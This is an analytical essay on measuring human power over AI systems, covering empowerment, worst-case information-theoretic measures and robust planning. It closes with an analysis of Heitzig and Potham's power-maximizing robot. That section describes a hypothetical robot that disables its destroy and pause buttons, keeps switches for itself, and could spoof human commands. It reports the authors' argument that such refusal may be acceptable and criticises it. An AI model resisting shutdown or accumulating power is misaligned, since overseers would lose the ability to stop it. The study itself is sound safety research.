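The stand-in does not carry over well to more complicated tasks. Myers and colleagues tried several assistants in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate human players. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with their assistant, 69 with one that moved at random and 5 with one that used Du and colleagues' method. In another kitchen, their assistant had learned to follow the human's lead. It waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, even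 though a different pot was nearly full.

### Where conditional figures mislead

Empowerment figures that are conditional on the AI's predicted behaviour include things the person can do only while the AI cooperates. The person facing the laser, for example, can walk past it only while the robot stands in the beam. If the robot is predicted to stay there, the person's empowerment is the same whether the robot is bolted to the floor or could leave at any moment.

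Yang and colleagues note that a state can remain reachable only because other agents bring it about, so a count of reachable states may not reflect a person's loss of influence. Empowerment is a better measure here because it counts only results that vary with the person's own actions. But it still counts in full any result that the AI produces whenever the person asks for it, because asking is one of the person's actions.

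People's conditional power can also rise while they become more dependent on the AI. Suppose the manufacturer of the self-driving car adds the eight extra destinations by replacing the manual door opener with a bigger battery. The passenger's conditional power rises, but their power after removal falls from 1 bit to 0, because they can no longer get out when the AI is off. An AI trying to maximize conditional power would recommend this change.

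The effect was milder in the lander study, where players' comments suggested that the better copilot gave them more stability but less control over the left and right thrusters. Most made good use of this trade, and players landed more often. Their success rate did not measure how well they would have flown if the copilot had stopped helping.

POWER has the same weakness when the human and the AI share the same goals. If they always had identical reward functions, they would collect identical rewards and have equal POWER in every state. Anything that raised the AI's POWER would raise the human's by the same amount, even if it did so by transferring control from the human to the AI. That is reasonable if their goals are identical and will stay so, but POWER does not account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

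The third problem is where π comes from. An AI that chooses its actions by their effect on human power has to predict its own later behaviour, and anyone who uses its estimate of that power relies on this prediction. Salge, Glackin and Polani distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from its estimate, which can be wrong if its model of the world is poor. Here the error could lie in the AI's model of itself. Estimating human power from observed behaviour, as Myers and colleagues do, removes the need for self-prediction, but people still can't tell from an AI's record today whether it will always drive as asked or stop doing so next year.

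Even an accurate forecast of occasional refusal barely changes the measured empowerment. If the AI locks the passenger in for the whole hour on one trip in a hundred, chosen at random, the passenger's empowerment falls only from 3 bits to about 2.93. Averaging makes sense for a passenger who takes many trips and can tolerate a lost hour, but not if a single refusal could be permanent. This is one reason to consider worst-case measures instead.

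Empowerment can also be high when most of a person's options are terrible. In an online discussion of the idea, one participant imagined an AI that gives people a control panel for the universe that they aren't intelligent enough to operate. If the panel has 1,024 buttons and each reliably does something different, the person has 10 bits of empowerment. They still have 10 bits if 1,023 of the buttons cause different disasters and they can't tell which one is safe. Effective empowerment does not solve this, because someone who presses buttons at random also gets 10 bits.

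Another participant replied that any sensible model of an agent must allow for limited intelligence. Heitzig and Potham designed their measure to allow for it, as *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) explains. Asking whether people could attain particular goals, given how they actually choose, at least separates the safe button from the rest, but the answer still depends on what the AI does after someone presses the button.

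Finally, using power often means giving up options, so an AI that keeps measured power high may stop people from doing what they want. When Du and colleagues gave the variance term too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a lander can reach many more places from the air than from the ground. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer choices of where to go on holiday after having a child, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having one.

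## Measuring power when the AI may refuse, oppose or disappear

A conditional measure can allow for noncooperation without a new formula, because the AI's policy is one of the measure's inputs. An analyst can find out what people could do if the AI were off by replacing the expected policy with "off". An analyst who doesn't know how the AI will behave can run the calculation for every policy that seems possible, then keep the lowest figure or take an average. This choice can reverse the ranking of two cars.

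### Power with the AI removed

Power after removal is E(s; π_off), where π_off is a policy that does nothing and the rest of the model stays the same. For the parked car it is 1 bit, since the passenger can stay or walk next door. But that figure depends on what "off" means. If the AI stops while the car is moving along a motorway, the passenger can't get out and for the time being has 0 bits. If "off" means that nobody had built the AI, the car would have a steering wheel, and a passenger who could drive would have 3 bits. The AI would then have added nothing to their choice of places.

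Published work uses several baselines. Heitzig and Potham suggest modelling a defunct robot as one that "passes" at every step, either temporarily or permanently. In Yang and colleagues' reference case, the assistant is present but acts at random. An AI that does nothing differs from one that is absent. In Salge and Polani's example, a robot standing still in a laser beam blocks it so that a person can walk past. If someone removes the robot, the person can no longer do so.

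The right baseline depends on the question. Someone planning for an outage tonight should assume the skills and spare equipment people have now. Asking whether the AI made people more powerful requires a comparison with a world that never had it, where people would have built and learned other things. Anyone reporting a figure for power after removal should therefore state what replaces the AI, when the AI stops and for how long.

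### The worst of a set of policies

Removal is only one of the things that could happen. Let Π be the set of policies the AI might follow, and let p be the pattern in which the person chooses among their actions. If the person knows which policy the AI is following, their worst case is the lowest of the separate capacities:

min over π in Π of max over p of I(h; s′ | s, π).

If they don't know, they have to settle on one pattern that does reasonably well against every policy, and the order changes:

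max over p of min over π in Π of I(h; s′ | s, π).

This is a worst-case version of empowerment, and its mathematics predates the concept of empowerment. In *The Capacity of a Class of Channels*, Blackwell, Breiman and Thomasian (1959) studied how fast a sender can transmit when one method of coding and decoding has to work for every channel in a class, which engineers call a *compound channel*. The channel stays the same throughout, but neither the sender nor the receiver knows which one it is.

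Not knowing the AI's policy can lower the figure but never raise it. For example, suppose a car has ten buttons, and its AI drives to the station when one of them is pressed but ignores the other nine. A passenger who knows which button works has 1 bit, because they can choose whether to go. A passenger who doesn't know does best to press all ten equally often. The car then moves one time in ten, and the passenger has 0.47 bits.

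Watching what happens closes this gap, since the passenger can try each button once. Shrader and Permuter (2007), in *Feedback Capacity of the Compound Channel*, explain that a sender who can see what arrives, and faces a finite class of memoryless channels, can use a few transmissions to test the channel and then do as well as if they had known it all along. They prove that the same capacity holds for infinite classes.

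A figure in bits sometimes doesn't reflect any of what a person loses by not knowing the AI's policy. In the earlier example of a car with one button for home and one for work, the AI might either always obey the buttons or always swap them. Each policy gives the passenger 1 bit of empowerment. Pressing the buttons equally often conveys the full bit under both policies, so the compound-channel figure is also 1 bit, even though a passenger who doesn't know the policy can't tell which button leads home.

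Yet a passenger who doesn't know the policy can't be sure of getting home. If they press "home" with probability q, they get home with probability q when the AI obeys and 1 − q when it swaps. The smaller of these probabilities is largest at q = 1/2, so the best chance they can guarantee is 1/2. The same is true of getting to work.

The answers differ because channel capacity is a long-run rate. Over a hundred trips, a passenger can use one to learn whether the AI swaps the buttons and still have 99 useful trips left. A passenger can usually tolerate one wasted trip, but someone pressing an emergency stop for the first time may not get to press it again.

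### An AI that can change its behaviour

A test trip doesn't help the passenger predict the next one if the AI can choose again each time. Information theorists call this an *arbitrarily varying channel*, in which an adversary can change the channel's condition for every symbol. *Compound Arbitrarily Varying Channels* (Chaudhuri, Sangwan and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with a compound channel, whose condition is unknown but fixed. If the AI tosses a coin before each trip to decide whether to swap the buttons, the passenger is left with 0 bits, just as if the AI ignored the buttons. The AI can do this without knowing where the passenger wants to go.

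Csiszár and Narayan (1988), in *The Capacity of the Arbitrarily Varying Channel Revisited*, identified exactly when an adversary can reduce the capacity to zero. If the two ends share no secret, it is zero whenever the channel is *symmetrizable* and positive otherwise. In the notation for a person and an AI, a channel is symmetrizable if the AI has some rule U for choosing its action a such that

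Σₐ U(a | h′) P(s | h, a) = Σₐ U(a | h) P(s | h′, a)

for every pair of human actions h and h′ and every result s. On the left, the person does h while the AI imitates someone doing h′. On the right, they trade places. If the two sides are always equal, nobody looking at the result can tell which action was the person's. Dey, Jaggi and colleagues (2024), in *Codes for Adversaries*, call this "spoofing".

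Suppose a person and an AI each vote yes or no, and a clerk sees only the number of yes votes. A total of one could be the person's vote or the AI's. If the AI votes as the person might have, no message gets through reliably, however many rounds there are. But if the person and the clerk share a secret code that the AI doesn't know, the person can send half a bit per vote whatever the AI does. People who send instructions through systems that an AI can also write to are in a similar position, and need some way to prove which instructions are theirs.

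Uncertainty about the kind of AI can do the same damage. In an example from Chaudhuri and colleagues, the receiver sees two entries, one genuine and one forged. One kind of adversary always puts the forgery second, and another always puts it first. A receiver who knows which kind they face can pick out the genuine entry, but one who doesn't know can't reliably recover anything.

An AI that interferes on every trip is an extreme case. Chen, Jaggi and Langberg (2014), in *A characterization of the capacity of online (causal) binary channels*, studied adversaries who may spoil at most a fixed fraction of the bits in a long message. They consider erasing a bit, which the receiver notices, and flipping it, which the receiver does not. For the two-button car, an erased bit is an open refusal to drive and a flipped bit is a trip to the wrong place. Their formulas, together with earlier ones that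 they cite, give these figures in bits per trip:

| Share of trips the AI may spoil | Refuses, can't see the buttons | Refuses, sees each press | Swaps, can't see the buttons | Swaps, sees each press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To reduce the figure to zero, an AI that sees each press must refuse at least half of all trips or misdirect at least a quarter. Open refusal does less damage because people know which trips to disregard. The damage also depends on what the AI can see and when. Chen and colleagues point out that an adversary who sees each bit only after a short delay does no more harm than random noise at the same rate.

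These figures assume a long series of trips, a carefully designed code, and someone who works out what the passenger meant from the car's movements. They are a good guide to whether people could still get a command through a system that an AI partly controls, but a much weaker one to whether a particular passenger gets home.

### Guaranteed chances of reaching a goal

A measure built on goals asks directly for the chance of success. If π_H is the person's policy, their guaranteed chance of reaching goal g from state s is

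V(s, g) = max over π_H of min over π in Π of Pr(reach g from s | π_H, π).

This measure is a worst-case form of goal-attainment capability. If some human policy makes its value 1, the person has the alpha-effectivity that the yes-or-no definitions require. In the two-button car, its value is 1/2 for each place.

Operations researchers have a standard way to compute such numbers. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one decision-maker picks an action in each state, and the state then changes with known probabilities. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) describes the robust version, which replaces the known probabilities with a set of possible ones, the *uncertainty set*. A policy's score is its expected return under the worst member of that set, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest score.

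An AI fits into this framework because fixing its policy also fixes the probability that each human action leads to each next state. A list of AI policies therefore defines an uncertainty set. If the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of reaching it, discounted for delay if the model includes a discount.

For arbitrary uncertainty sets, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Researchers therefore usually assume *rectangularity*, under which the worst case in one state doesn't limit the worst case in another. A computer can then repeatedly update each state's value, using the person's best choice there against the worst the AI could do. Under this assumption, refusing once doesn't make the AI any less able to refuse again.

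*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) connects two forms of this assumption with two kinds of game. If the worst case can differ for each action the person takes, the problem corresponds to a game in which the AI sees the person's move before replying. If the AI must choose its behaviour in a state before knowing the person's action there, the problem corresponds to a game with simultaneous moves. In the building with two exits, the coin-tosser's guaranteed chance of success on one attempt falls from 1/2 to 0 if a camera lets the AI see the chosen exit before it responds.

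Abate and colleagues warn that worst-case planning is often too cautious. Their example is a drone flying in wind that is uncertain but doesn't adapt to work against the drone. This criticism applies less to an AI, which can observe people and choose its behaviour in response. It still applies in part, because most of the ways an AI might fail to cooperate, such as a fault or a blanket refusal, aren't targeted either.

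### A probability of noncooperation

A measure can also give each kind of behaviour a probability. To see what this does to the release handle, it helps to use a score that rewards reliability. Heitzig and Potham's measure of a person's power is

log2 Σ C(g)²,

where C(g) is the person's chance of attaining goal g, with a discount for delay that the car example can ignore. Squaring makes certainty count for more. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while someone with four goals, each attainable only half the time, has 0 bits. One of their reasons for choosing the exponent 2 is symmetry. A person who can pick any of k outcomes scores log2 k, and a person whose fate is a random draw among k outcomes scores −log2 k. If the guaranteed chances in the two-button car go into this formula, the passenger has −1 bit, the same as if a coin decided where they went.

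Now apply the score to the parked car, in a calculation invented for illustration. On each trip the AI locks the door with probability e and leaves the car where it is. Otherwise it drives as asked. There are eight places, including the present one. Without the release, the passenger is sure of staying put and has a chance of 1 − e of reaching each of the other seven. With the release, they are also sure of getting next door. The scores are

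without the release: log2 [1 + 7(1 − e)²]

with the release: log2 [2 + 6(1 − e)²].

| Chance of a locked door, e | Without the release | With the release | Gain from the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 |
| 0.01 | 2.975 bits | 2.978 bits | 0.004 bits |
| 0.1 | 2.74 bits | 2.78 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 0.5 | 1.46 bits | 1.81 bits | 0.35 bits |
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

At e = 0.01 the handle adds about 0.004 bits, but in the worst case, where the AI locks the door, it adds a whole bit. Adding eight destinations instead would raise the score by almost 1 bit at the same e, more than 250 times what the handle adds. A manufacturer who could make only one of these changes and chose by this score would fit the handle only if the AI locked the door on more than two trips in three, whereas one who chose by the worst case would always fit it.

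Neither answer is a mistake, but the score treats each trip as independent of the ones before it. Suppose instead that on each trip there is a 1% chance that the AI turns against the passenger permanently. Because the change is permanent, the chance that it has already happened grows with every trip. By the 110th trip it is above two-thirds, and from then on the handle is worth more than the destinations. Heitzig and Potham's suggested correction for a corrupted robot also uses a rate of permanent change.

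The value of e is hard to estimate. If the AI has driven a thousand trips without locking the door, and each trip was an independent test, e is probably below about 0.3%. But the trips may not be independent tests. An AI might drive everywhere it is asked except to the workshop that could replace it, and a passenger who had never tried to go there would have seen no refusals.

### Failure of some AI systems but not others

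People rarely depend on a single AI system, and it may be reasonable to assume that the systems they depend on will not all stop cooperating at once. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) applies this idea to robust Markov decision processes. It allows any state's probabilities to depart from their expected values, but limits how many states can do so. The worst case is then less severe, because the adversary cannot change every state. The uncertainty set is also no longer rectangular, since a departure in one state leaves fewer for the others.

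The same idea extends to n AI systems, of which at most k fail to cooperate. For every group of k systems, the analyst assumes that those k do the worst on their lists while the rest cooperate, works out what people can still bring about, and keeps the lowest result. This measure equals conditional power when k = 0 and the full worst case when k = n.

This measure can distinguish situations in which conditional power is the same. Suppose two towns each have eight destinations and two AI taxi services. In the first town, both services go to all eight destinations, while in the second, each goes to a different four. A resident of either town has 3 bits of power while both services cooperate. If one service refuses, the resident still has 3 bits in the first town but only 2 in the second.

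The analyst also has to specify how a failing system can affect the others. If one service's cars can block the only road, its failure can also stop a second service. The limit k is credible only if the systems fail separately. Suppose each of three systems has a 1% chance of becoming uncooperative. If they are independent, the chance that two or more do so is about 3 in 10,000. If all three run copies of the same model under different brand names and fail together, the chance is 1 in 100, the same as for a single system.

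### When every worst-case figure is zero

If an AI is capable enough to block everything people might try, their worst-case power is zero in every situation, so a worst-case measure can't rank one situation above another. For example, if a car's AI can jam the release handle as well as lock the door, the passenger has 0 bits of worst-case power with or without the handle, so the measure gives no reason to fit one. This is the same problem as with Garrabrant's meteor, and it gets worse as AI systems become more capable, which is when people most want a measure of control.

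One response is to consider only what the AI can physically do or has not committed to avoid. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* uses a version of this approach. In its model, the person plans for the worst action the robot's commitments allow, so each new commitment can make their plans less cautious. This caution affects the person's behavior, but the resulting measure of their power is still conditional on the robot's actual policy.

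Limited resources can also constrain an opponent. *The Arbitrarily Varying Channel with Colored Gaussian Noise* (2019) calculates the least power a jammer needs to imitate the sender, and shows that some communication remains possible if the jammer has too little power. An AI with limited money, energy or computing time may likewise be unable to block everything at once.

This reply gives up protection against anything missing from the list. Engineers can inspect a mechanical handle, but they may not think of every way a capable AI could keep someone from reaching it. A promise from the AI shortens the list only if the AI can't break it later.

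Limiting the number of failures also avoids the zero, but it ignores any common cause that would make all the systems fail together. Weighting each behaviour by its likelihood gives the handle some value even if the AI might jam it. But the result is then an average rather than a guarantee, and as the locked-door figures show, an average can make protection against a rare disaster look almost worthless.

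Abate and colleagues offer a way to break ties that needs no probabilities. In one of their examples, a decision-maker in a state with no reward can try to reach a rewarding one by either of two actions. One succeeds with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ could be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case, ξ is 0 and neither action works, so they have the same worst-case score. But the second action is better for every other value of ξ, so it *dominates* the first. They show that there is always a policy that is both best in the worst case and undominated.

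The release handle passes this test. It adds a bit against an AI that only locks the door, makes no difference against one that also jams the handle, and never takes anything away. But dominance can't settle harder choices, such as one between the handle and eight extra destinations. The destinations help if the AI cooperates and the handle helps if the AI locks the door, so neither dominates the other.

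When people cannot guarantee control over an AI, they may still have a weaker guarantee. Chaudhuri and colleagues also study a receiver who must either recover the message or correctly identify which kind of adversary is at work. The receiver can do this in some cases where reliable communication is impossible. For people instructing an AI, this would mean that either their instruction takes effect or they find out that something is interfering with it. Finding out is valuable mainly if they have another way to act.

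Given these drawbacks, calculating several worst cases seems better than arguing over which one to use. The first can assume that the AI might only refuse to drive, the second that it might also lock the door, and the third that it might also jam the handle. The earliest case in which the passenger's figure is zero shows how capable an AI has to be before people lose control. The figure reaches zero once the AI can lock the door, unless the car has the handle, in which case the AI must also be able to jam it.

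### Dependence and exposure

If conditional power, power after removal and worst-case power are all measured in the same unit, they can be subtracted to give two further measures. *Dependence* is conditional power minus power after removal, which is how much power people would lose if the AI went away. In one of their models, Heitzig and Potham write y for a person's power while the robot is active and x for the person's power while it is paused, so the person's dependence is y − x. *Exposure* is power after removal minus worst-case power, which is how much more power people would lose if the AI stayed and worked against them.

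In the table below, the worst case covers an AI that can refuse to drive or lock the door but can't jam the handle.

| Car | Conditional power | Power after removal | Worst case | Dependence | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| With the release handle | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| With eight more destinations | 4 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit |
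| With eight more destinations and no manual door opener | 4 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits | 0 bits |

The handle removes the exposure without changing the dependence. The extra destinations leave exposure unchanged and slightly increase dependence. The last car also has no exposure, but only because its passenger has nothing left for a hostile AI to take once the AI's help is gone. Low exposure is therefore good only if the power that remains after the AI is removed is high enough to be worth protecting.

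Both differences can be negative. Dependence is negative when the AI gets in people's way, as when Salge and Polani's robot stands next to a person and blocks their path. Exposure is negative when switching the AI off would restrict people more than anything on the list of things the AI might do. Suppose the worst thing on the list is refusing to drive. In the car whose door needs a signal from the AI, the passenger then has 1 bit if the AI refuses, but 0 bits if it is off. People in that position have a reason not to use an off switch, even if it works perfectly.

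## What an AI built to maximize human power does with its own off switch

If switching an AI off would leave people with fewer options, an AI built to maximize those options has a reason to stop them from doing it. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, worked out when this would happen for one such design. They published the work in two versions, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* in August 2025 and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* in August 2026. The off switch causes difficulty even when only one person is involved, though much of both papers concerns how to share power fairly among many.

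### How the robot scores a person's power

Heitzig and Potham call the AI a robot. It has a model of the world and a list of goals the person might have, but it never tries to work out which of them the person has. It also has a model of how someone with each goal would behave, which can include habits and mistakes.

*Goal-attainment capability*, written C(s, g), is the chance that a person in state s who has goal g will reach it, discounted for delay. The 2026 version defines it one step at a time:

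- If s already achieves g, then C(s, g) = 1.
- If s is a final state that does not achieve g, then C(s, g) = 0.
- In any other state, C(s, g) is the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′, multiplied by a discount slightly below 1.

With a discount of 0.99, a goal that the person is sure to reach in ten steps has a capability of 0.90. The person's individual power in bits is then

I(s) = log2 X(s), where X(s) = Σ C(s, g)^ζ

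and the sum runs over all the possible goals. X is the effective number of goals the person can attain. The exponent ζ sets how much reliability matters.

With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham recommend, the formula is the same as the earlier score for the parked car. It gives 1 bit for a choice between two certain outcomes, but 0 bits for a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes in total. If ζ were 1, both choices would be worth 1 bit.

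The 2026 paper derives this formula from a list of requirements. One is that power should rise when capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so ζ must be greater than 1. Another is that a person's power over two unrelated matters should be the sum of their power over each, which leads to the logarithm. The requirements don't fully determine C, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest form that meets them for pragmatic reasons.

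The amount of power a person has under Heitzig and Potham's formula depends heavily on how human mistakes are modeled. Suppose each option leads to a different goal, and the person is 20 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one. The best number of options is then about 19, which gives the person 2.4 bits of power. With a panel of 1,024 buttons, the same person would press the right one only about 2% of the time and would have −1.4 bits of power, though their empowerment would be 10 bits.

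The robot's objective covers the future as well as the present. With one person and the settings in the 2025 paper's numerical examples, it is equivalent to minimizing the expected total of a penalty applied at each step, with later penalties discounted. The penalty is 1/X, where X is the number of effective goals the person has at that step. Going from one goal to two therefore reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.5, while going from 100 to 101 reduces it from 0.01 by only about 0.0001.

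The robot doesn't always take the action with the lowest expected cost. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to

(expected cost)^(−β),

which Heitzig and Potham call *soft maximization*. They used β = 5 in an experiment, which makes an action 32 times as likely as one that costs twice as much. One reason for the softness is that the measure probably misses some important aspects of power, and a robot that maximized it fully might push those aspects to extremes. The drawback is that the robot sometimes takes actions it rates as terrible. The 2025 paper gives the example of a switch that destroys the world, which such a robot would flip with some small probability. It suggests that the robot should allow for such slips when it plans, but make fewer of them when it acts.

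### What the person expects of the robot

In both papers the robot calculates C under its own actual policy, so X and I measure conditional power.

The papers differ in what the modelled person expects. In the 2025 version, the person plans for the worst action the robot's commitments still allow. This affects what the person does but not how the robot scores the result. Heitzig and Potham say they included this pessimism to encourage the robot to make commitments, not because it is realistic. The 2026 version drops it and gives the robot a model of human behaviour that can reflect the robot's past actions but not its secret plans.

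An example in the 2025 paper shows why commitments raise the score. A robot can do task A or task B, and a person who wants one of them has two buttons to press. The robot can do a task without waiting, commit to a meaning for each button, or wait for a press without revealing how it will respond. If it keeps its plan secret, either button might lead to the wrong task, so both look equally bad to the person, who presses one at random. With ζ = 2, the person's power is as follows.

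| What the robot does | Chance of getting A if they want A | Chance of getting B if they want B | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does A without waiting | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Waits, with a secret plan for each button | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 bit |
| Commits, and the person always presses correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Commits, and the person presses correctly nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 bits |

Committing scores higher than acting without waiting as long as the person presses the right button more than about 71% of the time. Below that rate, the robot would score higher by picking a task itself.

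Unlabelled buttons therefore score worse than no buttons at all. This answers the objection in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* that a remote control for the universe does little for someone who doesn't know what its buttons do. Empowerment would assign a full bit to the secret plan, as it did to the car that might swap home and work.

Even if the person were not pessimistic and instead treated the robot's possible responses as equally likely, they would still press at random and the scores would be the same. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove more generally that the robot can do no better than to commit at the start to the policy it would have followed anyway, provided the person is perfectly rational, thinks the robot might do anything it has not ruled out, and cares only about outcomes and not about whether the robot makes promises.

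This last condition limits how much the result can help with safety. The commitment helps because the person then knows what to expect, but it doesn't make the robot's plan less harmful. A robot that intends to disable its off switch has the same reason to commit to its plan as one that intends to leave the switch alone. Both papers also assume that the robot cannot break its commitments. Once it rules out an action, the model removes that action from its options.

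The same concern for reliability makes the robot check its orders. If the person gives the wrong command one time in ten and has a discount factor of 0.99, asking for one confirmation raises their capability for each of two goals from 0.89 to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly because of the delay. (In the 2025 version, which doesn't discount the first round, the robot asks twice.) The robot eventually obeys, because a person whose commands never took effect could not achieve their goals.

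### The pause and destroy buttons

Heitzig and Potham's off-switch example has two buttons. One pauses the robot and can restart it, and the other destroys it. While active, the robot can enable or disable the buttons.

The person has y effective goals while the robot is helping and a smaller number, x, while it is paused or destroyed. Each working button adds one more goal, because pausing or destroying the robot is also a goal the person might have. In the paper's numerical example, y is 100 and x is 90.

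| State | Effective goals | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Active, neither button enabled | y | 100 |
| Active, pause enabled | y + 1 | 101 |
| Active, both enabled | y + 2 | 102 |
| Paused, only pause enabled | x + 1 | 91 |
| Paused, both enabled | x + 2 | 92 |
| Destroyed | x | 90 |

At each step when the buttons work, the person puts or keeps the robot on pause with probability p and destroys it with probability q. Heitzig and Potham assume for this example that the robot always takes the best action by its own score, so it compares three policies: keeping both buttons disabled, enabling only pause, and enabling both.

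With γ as the robot's discount and a cost of 1/X per step, keeping both disabled has a total cost of

(1 / y) / (1 − γ).

Enabling only pause costs

[(1 − γp) / (y + 1) + γp / (x + 1)] / (1 − γ).

The formula for both buttons is similar but adds a term for the chance that the robot is permanently gone. With γ = 0.99, the formulas give these totals, where lower is better.

| Chance of each press, per step | Neither enabled | Pause only | Both enabled | Robot's choice |
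|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01, q = 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.046 | Pause only |
| p = 0.01, q = 0.0001 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.983 | Both |
| p = 0.2, q = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.012 | 1.056 | Neither |

When x and y are large and close together, simpler conditions are nearly right. If d = y − x is the number of goals the person loses when the robot stops, then enabling pause beats enabling neither button when

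γpd < 1,

and enabling both beats enabling only pause when

γq(1 + d(1 − γp)) < 1 − γ.

The first condition arises because an enabled pause button gives the person one extra goal, but using it removes about ten goals for as long as the robot is paused. The gain and loss balance when the robot is paused roughly a tenth of the time. Heitzig and Potham report that, in simulation, the robot enables pause but not destroy when p is below about 1/11, as long as q is not negligible.

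The second condition is much stricter because destruction is permanent. At a discount factor of 0.99, losing something forever counts as much as losing it for 100 steps. If p is 0.01, the robot leaves the destroy button enabled only if the person presses it less often than about once in 1,200 steps.

Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot will disable the destroy button for most combinations of the numbers. It will enable the pause button unless p, q or d is too large.

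The 2025 paper makes the pause button look safer than this. For y = 100 and p = q = 0.01, it reports that the robot disables both buttons only if x is about 1 or less, meaning the person can do almost nothing without the robot. The 2026 formulas put this threshold at about 49. The 2025 figure appears to omit the chance that someone destroys the robot while it is active. With the corrected threshold, a person who would lose just over half of their effective goals when the robot stops could be unable to pause it.

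The result for the pause button also depends on the units. The 2026 paper introduces x and y as bits, but its formulas treat them as numbers of goals, as the 2025 paper does. Going from 100 goals to 90 loses only 0.15 bits. If x and y were bits, the robot would disable the pause button if the person used it more than about once in 1,000 steps. A third way is to count each of the 100 goals twice, once with the robot paused afterwards and once without, as the papers' rule for unrelated choices suggests. The pause button would then double the person's effective goals, and the robot would never disable it. Under all three ways of counting, the robot would disable the destroy button unless the person rarely pressed it. Even under the third, it would do so if the person would press the button more than about once in 240 steps.

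### Why a conditional score leads to this

The robot computes y assuming that it will keep helping. The example leaves out the possibility that the robot becomes harmful or mistaken, so stopping it can only reduce what the person can do. Being able to destroy the robot counts as one more option, like one more destination for the car, and is worth about 0.014 bits. The same omission hid the value of the release handle.

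The press probabilities have a similar gap, because the person pauses or destroys the robot at a fixed rate, whatever the robot has been doing. Real people would mostly reach for an off switch because something had gone wrong. In the example, the robot treats a high p only as more time the person will spend without help, and not as evidence that it may be doing something wrong. The robot is therefore most likely to disable the pause button when people most often want to use it.

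Whether the robot disables its pause button also depends on d, the person's dependence on the robot, measured in goals. A robot that becomes more helpful raises y, and if people lose skills while it works for them, x falls as well. Both changes increase d, so the robot disables the button at a lower rate of pausing. If d grew from 10 to 50 because y rose from 100 to 140, the robot would disable the button once the person used it on more than about one step in 76. Getting better at its job could therefore lead a robot to disable a button it had previously left working, even if its objective stayed the same.

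A robot that overestimates its usefulness would make the same change even if it had not succeeded. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models and lead to wishful thinking, particularly about human behaviour. An error in y, x, p or q would directly affect whether people can stop the robot.

The robot can behave this way without valuing its own survival. In another of their 2025 examples, the robot can give the person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds slightly to the person's power, but taking it leaves them with one goal, staying alive. If they otherwise have 100 effective goals and the discount is 0.99, the robot hands over the pill only if the chance of their taking it is below about one in a million per step. The robot treats the destroy button in much the same way, as an option that adds little to the person's power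 if they have it and removes a lot if they use it.

The score can also favour a robot that accumulates power of its own. The 2025 paper describes a hypothetical robot that opens boxes of switches, each controlling some part of the world. Only the robot can read most of the labels. It gives the person the switches whose labels they can read and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person can't use would delay the next box. The person's measured power rises with every box, but the robot's power rises faster. Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether this is a problem if human power rises too. It would be a problem if the robot ever stopped cooperating, because it could use the switches it kept against the person.

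Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the robot may sometimes refuse to let people destroy or even pause it. They argue that it is unclear whether this is undesirable, because the robot refuses only when refusing increases human power as they measure it. This is reasonable for a robot that really will keep helping. Someone who depends on a ventilator may be glad that a visitor can't unplug it. But the argument relies on the measure in question. If conditional power leaves out the main reason for having an off switch, people aren't necessarily better off when disabling the switch increases it.

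Both papers also list corrigibility among the robot's likely behaviours, mainly because it asks for confirmation and hesitates before doing anything irreversible. A robot that disables its destroy button is corrigible in a narrower sense than usual, since people can redirect it but can't permanently stop it.

### Planning for a robot that fails or turns against people

An appendix to each paper suggests two ways to make the robot plan for its own failure. One is to add a chance to its world model that it becomes "defunct" at any step, temporarily or permanently, and does nothing while in that state. The other is to add a chance that it becomes permanently "corrupted" and works to reduce human power. Neither paper tests either method.

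The first correction should discourage the robot from making people dependent on it. Heitzig and Potham say the failure rate should exceed 1 − γ, which is 0.01 per step when the discount factor γ is 0.99. At that rate, if failure is permanent, about half of the robot's total score comes from the time after it stops working. Power after removal then counts about as much as conditional power.

In the self-driving car example, replacing the manual door opener with a bigger battery raises the number of places the passenger can reach from 8 to 16 while the AI works, but lowers it from 2 to 1 when the AI is off. A robot that ignored failure would compare penalties of 1/8 and 1/16 per trip and recommend the battery. If the robot gave half the weight to the time after failure, the average penalties would be about 0.31 with the door opener and 0.53 with the battery, so it would keep the door opener.

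This correction would have less effect on how the robot treats the destroy button. The person loses less by destroying a robot that will soon fail anyway, so the robot should tolerate a somewhat higher chance of being destroyed. But a defunct robot does no harm, so the correction gives the person no reason to destroy it.

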